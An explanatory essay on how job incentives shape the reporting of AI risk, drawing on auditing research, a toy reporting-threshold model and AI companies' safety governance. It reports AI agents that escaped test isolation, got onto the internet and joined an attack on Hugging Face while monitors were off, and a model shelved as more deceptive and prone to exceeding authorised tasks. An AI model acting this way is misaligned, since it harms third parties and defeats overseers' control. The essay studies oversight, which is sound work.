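# Who in AI development is rewarded for reporting bad news

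## How a job can reward or punish bad news

Companies that train the most capable general AI models rely on many people to judge how dangerous those models are. Some work on the companies' own safety or risk teams. Others test models from outside, regulate them for a government, insure the firms that use them, or look for flaws for a fixed fee per flaw. All of them sometimes learn something that a project's backers would rather not hear, and the consequences of reporting it vary widely between these jobs.

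Bad news here means a finding that a system, project or company is more dangerous, less capable, further behind schedule or costlier than its backers say. A downside estimate is a judgement of how likely bad outcomes are and how large they would be. A standing incentive is a reward or penalty that comes with a role's pay, tenure, access or legal duties, and so applies to whoever holds the role. Even if an insurer's actuary and a product manager read the same test results equally honestly, they face different incentives. The actuary's employer loses money if the estimate of danger is too low, while the product manager misses a launch date if it is high.

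### What a warning can cost or earn

A warning can change the pay, tenure, access and reputation of the person who gives it. The best measurements of these effects come from financial auditing, where accountants have delivered bad news in public for decades.

Elizabeth Cowle and Stephen Rowe studied audit firms that issue adverse opinions on their clients' internal controls, the checks a company keeps on its own books. These firms had a 2.8% lower growth rate in their client lists and earned 4.2% less in fees, according to Colorado State University's *Auditors’ leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests*. The loss was larger when the criticised client was prominent. These are correlations, and strict firms may differ from lenient ones in other ways. But strict firms regained some of the lost growth when they issued fewer adverse opinions, which suggests clients were reacting to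 the opinions themselves.

Eric Lohwasser found that companies are more likely to fire their auditors when earnings fall just short of analysts' expectations (Colorado State University, *Companies that miss earnings expectations are more likely to fire their auditors*, 2023). A more lenient auditor might have allowed a questionable accounting entry that would have closed the gap.

Access matters most to outside testers of AI models, who cannot examine what a company declines to show them. Reputation, unlike the other incentives, can punish both reporting bad news and failing to report it. A strict auditor puts off clients, but one that misses a major problem can ruin its reputation with everyone else. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, opens with the case of Coopers & Lybrand, an accounting firm that a US jury found liable to investors after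 its auditors failed to catch $985 million of overstated earnings at the drugstore chain Phar-Mor.

### When reporting pays

A toy model puts these pressures into one formula. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them for any real role.

Suppose someone believes, with probability *p*, that a system is dangerous. If they clear it and the harm then happens, that is a missed danger, and it costs them *M*. If they warn about a system that was safe, that is a false alarm, and it costs them *F*. Delivering bad news also costs them *C*, whether or not the warning turns out to be right: the client sulks, the promotion goes to someone else. Silence therefore costs *pM* on average. A warning costs *C* for certain, plus *F* with probability 1 − *p*. The warning is the cheaper course when

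$$pM > C + (1-p)F$$

$$p > \frac{F + C}{M + F}$$

The fraction on the right is the reporting threshold, meaning how likely a danger must seem before a person in that role is better off reporting it.

When *C* is zero, this is a standard rule of decision theory. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) covers decisions like this, in which the two errors carry different penalties. In an example from *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a false positive is penalized four times as heavily as a false negative, so the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. The standard rule has no term for the messenger's own troubles, so *C* adds one.

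Suppose a missed danger does society 1,000 units of harm and a false alarm does 50, through a delayed product and some wasted testing, for example. Hearing a true warning does society no harm, so *C* is zero and the threshold is 50/1,050, or about 5%. For a client-paid auditor, whom the inspected firm chooses and pays, let *M* = 20, *F* = 5 and *C* = 10. The threshold is then 15/25, or 60%. If a danger looks 30% likely, the public would badly want to know about it, but an auditor who acts only on this calculation would not report it.

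*M* could be as low as 20 for an auditor whose mistake costs society 1,000, partly because the auditor bears only a fraction of the harm and partly because the penalty may never arrive. A penalty of 200 with a one-in-ten chance that anyone traces the failure back to the auditor is an expected penalty of only 20. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) doubt that distant and uncertain legal threats can offset the immediate attractions of keeping a client happy. They also note that losing one client may end the career of the partner who runs that account, even though a large accounting firm can survive the loss.

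For that partner, *C* can exceed *M*, which raises the threshold above 100%. With *M* = 8, *F* = 5 and *C* = 10, the threshold is 15/13, so the partner would never give the warning, even if certain that the system is dangerous.

With these numbers, protecting an auditor who gives a true warning lowers the threshold more than moderately increasing the punishment for silence. Doubling the auditor's liability from 20 to 40 lowers the threshold from 60% to 33%. Removing *C*, so that the auditor loses nothing by giving a true warning, lowers it from 60% to 20%. Liability would have to rise to 70 to have the same effect.

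### Paying for warnings and paying for accuracy

An employer or regulator could also pay for bad news. Suppose a reward *B* goes only to people whose findings someone later confirms. A warning now earns *B* with probability *p*, and the threshold falls to

$$\frac{F + C}{M + F + B}$$

A reward of 20 lowers the client-paid auditor's threshold from 60% to 33%. Matching society's threshold takes a reward of 290, which is large compared with the other stakes. The advantage of *B* is that it pays nothing for warning about a system that proves safe.

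A bonus *A* for any alarm, right or wrong, instead reduces the numerator, making the threshold (*F* + *C* − *A*)/(*M* + *F*). For the same auditor, a bonus of 13.8 would match society's threshold almost exactly, but a bonus of 15 would lower the threshold to zero, so that it pays to report everything. No employer knows the other quantities well enough to set the bonus that precisely. If 100 systems each carry a 2% chance of danger, reporting all of them produces about 98 false alarms and a loss to society of 4,900, compared with 2,000 if none were reported.

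Rewards for confirmed findings can miss warnings that a company heeds, because once it withdraws the system, often nobody can establish whether the harm would have happened. So *B* works best for findings that a second person can reproduce immediately, such as a security flaw.

Acting on bad news can also weaken the incentive to work. *Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) models an employer whose employee has a private signal of whether a project will succeed. The employer can get the signal for free only if she does not then intervene in a way that affects the outcome. If she intervenes, the result depends less on how hard the employee worked at the start, so the employee has less reason to work hard. The paper concludes that she has to reward employees for coming forward, and that she should, where possible, commit to not cancelling some projects that she expects to lose money.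 That commitment is tolerable when the bad news concerns an unprofitable product, but if the news is that a system is dangerous, a promise to continue defeats the purpose of hearing it.

These incentives affect when people report a danger, which is separate from how likely they say it is. Pessimism is a tendency to give high estimates of danger, and accuracy is how closely someone's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Someone can have a low reporting threshold without being pessimistic. If they think a danger is 6% likely, they can report it as 6%, which is already high enough to act on given how much a missed danger would harm society compared with a false alarm.

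Weather forecasters have a well-developed way of paying for accuracy. They use what statisticians call strictly proper scoring rules, under which, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains, a forecaster does best by reporting their actual belief. The simplest is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared distance between the stated probability *q* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a forecaster who believes *p*, the expected penalty is

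$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

The slope of the expected score in *q*, the reported probability, is 2(*q* − *p*), which is zero only when *q* equals *p*, the probability the person believes. Reporting a higher or lower number makes the expected score worse. If pay simply rose with the danger reported, the person would earn the most by always reporting 100%, whatever they believed.

An honest estimate is also more useful to the people who receive it. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* notes that people using a calibrated estimate can adjust the threshold at which they act when the relative harm of false alarms and missed problems changes. A company board, a regulator and an insurer have different things to lose, but all three can use the same 6% estimate. They can do little with a 60% estimate that someone inflated for effect, unless they know by how much.

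Scoring testers' predictions requires outcomes, preferably many of them. If a tester puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and it doesn't occur, that is very weak evidence about the tester's accuracy. Nobody can directly pay testers for accuracy about the rarest and worst dangers, so the remaining option is to remove the known reasons for distortion.

### Why good motives do not remove the problem

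So far the people in the model care only about themselves. Most auditors and safety testers presumably care about others too, and that helps. If the client-paid auditor feels 5% of society's loss as their own, *M* rises by 50 and the threshold drops from 60% to 20%.

But the model takes *p* as given, and research by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein, Don Moore and others suggests that a person's interests can bias their estimate of it. Bazerman, Kimberly Morgan and Loewenstein argued in MIT Sloan Management Review that this bias is typically unconscious and enters while the person is still weighing the evidence. Most rules on conflicts of interest assume instead that a professional first forms an unbiased judgement and is then tempted to misreport it. In the model, an auditor with a threshold of 20% ought to speak up if the evidence supports 30%. If the auditor's interests bias that estimate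 down to 15%, the auditor stays silent and believes this is the right decision.

Their main evidence was a set of experiments on a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Loewenstein and his colleagues gave participants the case materials, assigned each one the role of plaintiff or defendant, and asked them to predict what a judge had awarded. The predictions were private and could not affect the ruling, but plaintiffs still predicted substantially larger awards than defendants did. Paying participants for accurate predictions had no measurable effect, nor did having them write an essay for the other side. When the researchers explained the bias in detail, participants came to expect it in their opponents but not in themselves. The bias shrank substantially, and almost every pair settled quickly, when participants read the materials before learning their roles. This remedy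 is hard to apply to a hired inspector, who usually knows who the client is before opening the first file.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested the idea on 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each read five deliberately ambiguous accounting problems. Those who imagined being hired by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The difference is statistically significant but modest, and the auditors' own valuations of the disputed items did not differ significantly between the groups.

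A second experiment, with 112 members of the public, tested private beliefs more directly. Agents advised either the buyer or the seller of a company that a panel of experts had valued at $14 million. They then gave the experimenter a private estimate of its value, with a bonus for coming close to the experts' figure. The estimates averaged $17.6 million among sellers' agents and $9.8 million among buyers' agents. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' valuation.

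How the agents were paid made no significant difference to these private estimates. Agents on a flat fee were biased too, and Moore and colleagues conclude that accountability to a partisan shaped belief more than money did. With about nine agents in each combination of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of money. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a flat fee will make an inspector neutral.

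The same thing happens when clients want alarming answers. Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files, and misled some into thinking they worked for the prosecution and others into thinking they worked for the defence. Those who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations, according to the abstract of *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013). Clients who want pessimistic assessments can get them from honest professionals, but the pessimism doesn't make the assessments more accurate.

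Newer results are more mixed. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 people with training in the field to assess a witness's credibility for the defence, for the accessory prosecution or for the court. Overall ratings did not differ significantly by client, but participants working for the defence selected evidence differently, putting more stress on whatever undermined the witness. Half of the participants used a structured method from intelligence analysis for comparing rival explanations, and it made no significant difference.

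"Impossibility" is too strong, because the auditors who imagined working for the company still rejected its accounts 71% of the time, though many had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal, and still had fresh misgivings. Unlike working auditors, the participants didn't risk prosecution or a lawsuit, which Moore and colleagues list as perhaps the most serious limit on their results. A job's structure can also encourage honesty. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) got more truthful reports from pollution auditors in Gujarat by changing who chose, paid and checked them.

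Reporting bad news gets harder over time. In their 2006 article, Moore and colleagues suggest how an honest auditor might end up in a cover-up. In the first year, the auditor lets through a practice at the edge of what the rules allow. In the second, the client goes slightly further, and objecting would call the first decision into question. By the third year, the auditor is endorsing a clear violation in the hope that the client will fix it, and by the fourth, both are hiding what they did earlier. Each approval raises *C* for the next warning, because the auditor would also have to admit to the earlier approvals.

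### Five questions to ask of any role

If sincerity is a poor guide to how someone will judge, the terms of their job are a better one. Five questions cover most of the terms that matter, for both safety teams and insurers.

1. Who chooses the person or body that does the job? A company with a free choice can pick whoever seems likeliest to approve.
2. Who pays, and for what else? By 1999 the major accounting firms drew 66% of their revenue from services other than audits, as Moore and colleagues report, so a harsh audit could put far more than the audit fee at risk.
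3. Who can end the role, whether by dismissal, by cutting the budget or by withdrawing access to the models?
4. Who sees the findings? Arthur Andersen had an internal group whose job was to hold its auditors to high standards. The firm's leaders overruled its recommendations on Enron.
5. What does the role lose by a miss, how soon, and how likely is anyone to trace the miss back to it?

The first three mostly determine *C*. The fourth also affects *M*, because a miss is hard to trace when nobody outside knows what the inspector found.

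Published AI evaluations rarely describe how the company or institute selected and paid the evaluators. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they described the testing, from 0 for no information to 2 for a comprehensive account. The average score for evaluator selection and pay was 0.15. Three reports, all by developers about their own models, scored 1. The seven reports by outside testers, three of them from the UK government's AI institute, scored 0.

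## Safety, risk and oversight roles inside AI companies

The first people to see a worrying test result usually work for the company that built the model. The company chose them, pays them, can reassign them, and largely decides who else hears what they found. Safety and oversight roles differ widely in power. A tester can write a memo, while a board committee at OpenAI can stop a release.

### Colleagues who want good news

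Anyone with a warning has to bring it to people whose plans it could disrupt. Product managers have launch dates, sales staff have customers waiting for the next model, and the people raising money have told investors roughly when to expect it. A false alarm hurts them this quarter, while a missed danger may never affect them, or may come to light after they have changed jobs. Chief executives are a partial exception because a disaster is easy to trace back to them, but they also answer to investors, whose pressure tends to grow before a stock market listing. OpenAI reportedly plans a listing for 2027 or sooner, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition critical of the company's 2025 restructuring.

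AI companies pay many of their staff, including safety staff, partly in shares. How this affects their willingness to report a danger depends on how much the danger would lower the share price. Suppose a safety researcher holds $3 million in shares (the figures are invented) and knows that reporting a danger will delay a launch and cut the share price by 2%, which would lose the researcher $60,000. If the danger would halve the company's value, staying silent risks a loss of $1.5 million, so the researcher is better off financially reporting it once it looks more than 4% likely. This is close to the 5% threshold that was best for society in the earlier example. But if the harm would fall mostly on strangers, and the shares would drop only 5% when it came out, staying silent risks a loss of $150,000 and the threshold rises to 40%.

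Shares therefore give staff a financial reason to be careful about dangers to the company. They give much less reason to worry about dangers the company would survive, and none to someone who expects to sell before the harm happens. If 500 colleagues have the same holding, the warning costs them $30 million in total, and they may well know who gave it.

### Testers, red teams and alignment researchers

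Red teams attack a model or its safeguards as an adversary would, and they are among the few people in an AI company whose job is to produce bad news. A working jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, shows that the red teamer did the job. A colleague can reproduce it in minutes, and the company can often patch it without cancelling anything. Anthropic also runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, sets a goal of having an internal red team that finds jailbreaks better than all the bounty's participants combined, so the team looks bad if it finds nothing.

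Dangerous-capability testers have a harder job. They measure whether a model could help someone do things like build a biological weapon or break into well-protected computers. They often report that it could not, and they are more likely to get that result if they try less hard. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in October 2024, it found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or take several attempts and keep the best. Anthropic disclosed this and judged the risk that it had underestimated its models to be low (Anthropic, 2026). The company had also finished one round of tests three days late, and it responded by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Even a tester acting in good faith can make a model look safer by running out of time and stopping early.

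The wording of a result can protect the tester. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a forthcoming model, had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). "Critical" is the most dangerous grade in OpenAI's safety rules. A tester who says only this much will hardly look foolish if the model turns out to be harmless, so in the toy model *F* falls almost to zero. This wording makes early warnings easier to give, but a board can't tell from it whether the chance of danger is 1% or 40%.

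In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards against biological and chemical misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after extensive work, including a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The decision was cautious and may well have been right, but nobody can yet determine whether it was.

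Close judgements also leave room for the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues found in auditors. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company still wrote a report on the model's potential for sabotage, rather than rely on that judgement alone.

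Alignment researchers study whether models pursue goals their makers did not intend. They can build a reputation outside the company by publishing a striking failure, so they gain more from bad news than most of their colleagues do. Inside the company, it matters more whether anyone has to act on the result. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a "blocking" alignment evaluation that the model had to get through before staff could use it. This gives the evaluators power, but it also gives everyone waiting for the model a reason to dispute a bad score.

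Employees who raise warnings can lose influence even if they keep their jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that people at the company who focused mainly on the safety of very advanced AI were "being increasingly marginalized". This is one critic's impression, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

### When a finding stops the company

Anthropic's earlier policies tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, the company committed not to train or deploy it. This looks like a good way to make a company take findings seriously, but it also means that reporting a dangerous capability could stop a model's training or deployment.

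Holden Karnofsky helped devise this kind of policy in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the drafting of the current version. He says staff understood the next set of safeguards to mean protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought models would quite possibly reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection ready in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be much the same.

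The people assessing the models therefore knew that declaring one over the line could do the company extreme damage. Karnofsky thought the public would benefit little, since rivals would carry on. He describes enormous pressure to declare that the models lacked the capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted the pressure gone. His account calls for some caution because he had been pushing for the change for about a year. But an employee has little to gain by volunteering that his company's risk assessments were under pressure.

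The toy model gives the same result. Suppose an assessor has the same stakes as the client-paid auditor, whose threshold was 60%, but a finding also halts the company. If the assessor's share of the resulting loss is 15, the threshold rises to 30/25, or 120%, so the assessor never reports the danger. The company meant the pause as a penalty for building something dangerous, but part of that penalty falls on the person who reports the danger.

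Under version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers the models the company has released and some that only its staff use. For each type of danger, the report estimates how much risk remains after safeguards, then separately explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if rivals' models make its own contribution look small. A finding of high risk no longer triggers a pause by itself. Karnofsky expects this to make honesty easier, because Anthropic no longer has to argue that it has met a standard.

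But an assessor may be freer to report a danger because nobody now has to act on it. Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the text forces a company to write a good report, and says Anthropic's staff have debated whether its new public safety goals will motivate people as much as the threat of a pause did. He thinks the goals will still motivate people, because missing one embarrasses the company, annoys its leaders and shows up in performance reviews. He also thinks the old threat was weaker than it looked. Anthropic could always revise its policy, and he doesn't believe any leading AI company would slow down much on its own because of a document like this.

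Which arrangement prevents more harm depends on how much more often assessors report dangerous models when a report doesn't trigger an automatic pause, and on how often the company then stops those models. Nobody has measured either rate. If a company builds 100 dangerous models under an automatic pause, its assessors might report 20, and it would stop all 20. If the decision to pause were separate from the finding, they might report 80, and the company would have to stop at least a quarter of those to match the earlier total. If assessors were already reporting 60 under the automatic pause, it would have to stop at least three quarters.

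The July 2026 version of the policy still contains some conditional promises to delay. One applies if Anthropic develops a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will also delay if its competitors can all make that argument and it falls short of them. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic's reason for the change is that if one developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

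These promises depend heavily on how the threshold is defined. In July 2026 Anthropic revised the definition so that a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors keep overall progress constant or slowing. The company explained the change, which is defensible because the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. The change also shows that pressure can affect a definition as well as a measurement. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose such revisions and also decide whether a model goes ahead.

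### Anthropic's policy officer and its trust

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member who carries out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, interprets it where it is unclear, approves decisions to develop or release models, and reviews major contracts. Company experts draft each Risk Report, and colleagues then look for weaknesses in its methods and gaps in its evidence. The chief executive and the officer receive the report with these criticisms and together make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the models. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them, and it gives the officer no fixed term or protection from dismissal. It bars outside reviewers of the reports from having a financial interest in Anthropic but does not bar the officer from having one.

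The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. Both bodies must approve a report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already impose the risk. The extra check is sensible because any company in a race can make that argument. The policy leaves open who decides whether the argument plays a major role, and the executives see the report first.

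In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must now brief it regularly. A trustee who asks an awkward question risks no shares or promotion, so *C* is low. But trustees have no general veto over releases, and they depend on the company for much of their information.

Colleagues who criticise a draft have some protection because their criticisms go to the board and the trust with the finished report, so there is a record if an executive overrides them. At least 200 employees also receive the report without redactions, which makes it hard for anyone to claim later that nobody knew. Until July 2026 everyone with regular clearance received it, but Anthropic cut the number because some of the information was too sensitive to share that widely in a growing company.

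Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. They can choose who receives the complaint, and at least one of the recipients is an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient sits on the board. The board hears about all such complaints every quarter. An employee who believes the chief executive followed every step but misjudged the danger has no breach to report, and is better off objecting while the report is in draft.

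### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI's equivalent rules are in its *Preparedness Framework*, whose current version dates from April 2025. An internal Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several departments, reviews the evidence on each model. According to OpenAI, the group can recommend steps such as approving a release, testing further or strengthening protections. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations", and a board committee oversees the decisions.

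The group's members can be fairly frank because their warnings do not stop anything by themselves, but leadership can also reject their advice every time. If harm followed a rejected warning, the record would show who rejected it. This gives executives some reason to listen, provided that somebody with authority later reads the record.

California can penalise OpenAI for failing to follow the framework it publishes under the state's AI transparency law. OpenAI wrote a separate document to serve as that framework in May 2026. The Not For Private Gain coalition calls it a watered-down version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that leaves out the advisory group's responsibility for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and the commitment to stop developing a model once it becomes critical. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach,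 including practices that go beyond the law. If the coalition is right, OpenAI could sideline its advisory group without violating the document that California can penalise it for breaking.

The Safety and Security Committee has more power. It belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and it can require safeguards or halt a release. Its duty is to the nonprofit's mission, and OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests when they make safety decisions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over whether OpenAI had stayed true to that mission. He said the committee had made two formal requests to delay a model. He also said that its requests for more data had held up a release on many other occasions, and that there had been no pushback.

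This court testimony is rare public evidence of an internal body delaying an AI company's products, but the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that its requests never caused them much trouble. Kolter also had some reason, in that court case, to show that the committee works.

Not For Private Gain identifies several weaknesses in the committee's position. Its members are part-time, and there is no public sign that they have their own staff for this work. In September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the board of the company it oversees. Under agreements with two state attorneys general, OpenAI had until late October to name a second such member. Two recent additions to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that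 are notable OpenAI customers. The nonprofit also owns a stake in OpenAI worth close to $200 billion, so a delay that reduced the company's value by 2% would cost the charity about $4 billion. Directors would not lose that money personally, but the charity would have less for the grants it wants to make.

A board can also have more formal power than it can use in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but he returned within days. Three directors whom Fortune describes as focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats. This is weak evidence of what would happen to a committee that blocked a model, because the dispute was not about a test result, but later directors know the outcome.

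### What warnings cost OpenAI in 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI missed a danger that its own staff had partly seen. It was testing AI agents for hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and got onto the internet. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain lists the earlier signs. One team had noticed the agents' improvised message board in May but hadn't grasped what it meant. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly.

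Stopping one evaluation in June would presumably have caused little disruption. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused new model training for two weeks after the attack. A spokesperson said that the pause and some extra safety work had delayed Astra by "a certain number of weeks". *M* was much larger than *F* for the company, but it may not have looked that way to the staff who advised carrying on in June, because a needless halt would have been their mistake, while the harm from the attack fell on the whole company.

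The Financial Times then reported that, at the end of July, OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026) relayed the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* and added OpenAI's denial a day later: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate subjects such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI says their leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. According to Calcalist, the company calls the change a deeper integration of safety into development.

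Testers who sit with the developers hear about problems earlier and can get them fixed without a fight. But they also work to the developers' deadlines, whereas the head of a separate team can combine several moderately worrying results and take them to senior management. Constantin notes that no single team now has a complete overview. There had been an earlier upheaval in 2024, when OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, who had set up the team the year before, to another research role, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. There is no evidence that either change was a punishment for a warning, but people whose employer can rearrange their team this easily have little security in their roles.

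The warnings about Astra had more effect. After announcing in early August that it could not rule out critical capabilities, OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence on Astra as signs of growing risk. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the critical rating, the first the company had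 given any model.

OpenAI's assessors found that Astra was critical, although under the Preparedness Framework a critical model needs adequate safeguards even during development. Karnofsky's account might lead one to expect them to avoid such a finding. One likely reason they made it is that the framework did not say what those safeguards had to be. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model became critical, and had not done so when Astra did. The company therefore chose its safeguards after it had the result, restarted its largest training run on August 28 and launched the model on September 3. A finding that delays a company by a few weeks is much easier to make than one that might delay it by years, but it also constrains the company much less.

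Later in September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for about eleven days after a research model gained limited internet access. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Jain, the head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks its users had authorised. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The shelving is the clearest case of the year in which OpenAI dropped a product because of an internal safety result.

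OpenAI is also trying to change who bears the burden of proof. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, it argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks like those used in aviation and nuclear power. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI added that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

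Under the older arrangement, a project goes ahead unless someone objects, so a frightened or undecided tester helps it along by keeping quiet. Where a project really can't proceed without a safety case, the people who want to launch must persuade the doubters, and remaining unconvinced takes less courage than raising an alarm. The weak point is then the people who write and approve the case, since their colleagues are waiting for them to say yes. OpenAI calls rigorous safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that they are harder to build for AI than for aircraft.

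Competition also affects how much a company loses by acting on a warning. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says its pause hurt its competitive position. It has proposed that developers agree on thresholds at which each must show adequate safeguards before going further. If every company had to stop at the same point, a person whose finding stopped one of them would no longer be giving its competitors an advantage.

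### Alarming results as advertising

Some bad news about a model is also advertising for it. OpenAI's critical rating means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A security company would pay for a model that can find such flaws. Two days after confirming the rating, OpenAI launched the model with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the industry's name for AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) OpenAI gave the most powerful hacking abilities only to a small group of trusted testers, a sensible precaution that also makes the product sound exclusive.

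Publicity like this acts as the toy model's bonus *A*, which rewards any alarm, right or wrong. With the auditor's stakes, a bonus of 5 lowers the reporting threshold from 60% to 40%. OpenAI did lose weeks and take on stricter security because of the rating, and there is no sign that it exaggerated the result to sell the model. An accurate finding can also help sales. But a company loses less by reporting that its model is dangerously capable than by reporting most other kinds of bad news, and people who hear such a warning should take that into account.

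Failures of control do not help a company sell its models. OpenAI took a week to notice what its model had done in the Hugging Face attack, and acknowledged afterwards that the monitors designed to read the model's reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Models from Anthropic and Meta have also got into other organisations' systems after someone accidentally left them in an environment that was not properly sealed off, according to Not For Private Gain. Customers have no use for a model that deceives people either, so the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of candour at OpenAI than the critical rating that came with a launch.

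## Outside evaluators and what they depend on

Outside evaluators test a company's models, or review its claims about the models' safety, without working for it. They have no launch date to meet, and no manager at the company can reassign them. But they depend on the company for access to its models and records, and often for funding.

Companies can also choose not to use outside evaluators. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for seven years before founding AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts," he said in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, says in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that its members use outside assessments "where appropriate".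 *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial exception, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which signatories must undergo independent evaluations, at least when they can find a qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, and Meta had not signed when the paper came out in January.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, is funded mainly by donations from foundations, individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. METR has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It can afford to do so because it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's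 *Updates*. METR's *Careers* advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs, which matters because an evaluator that pays badly will lose its best testers to the companies they test.

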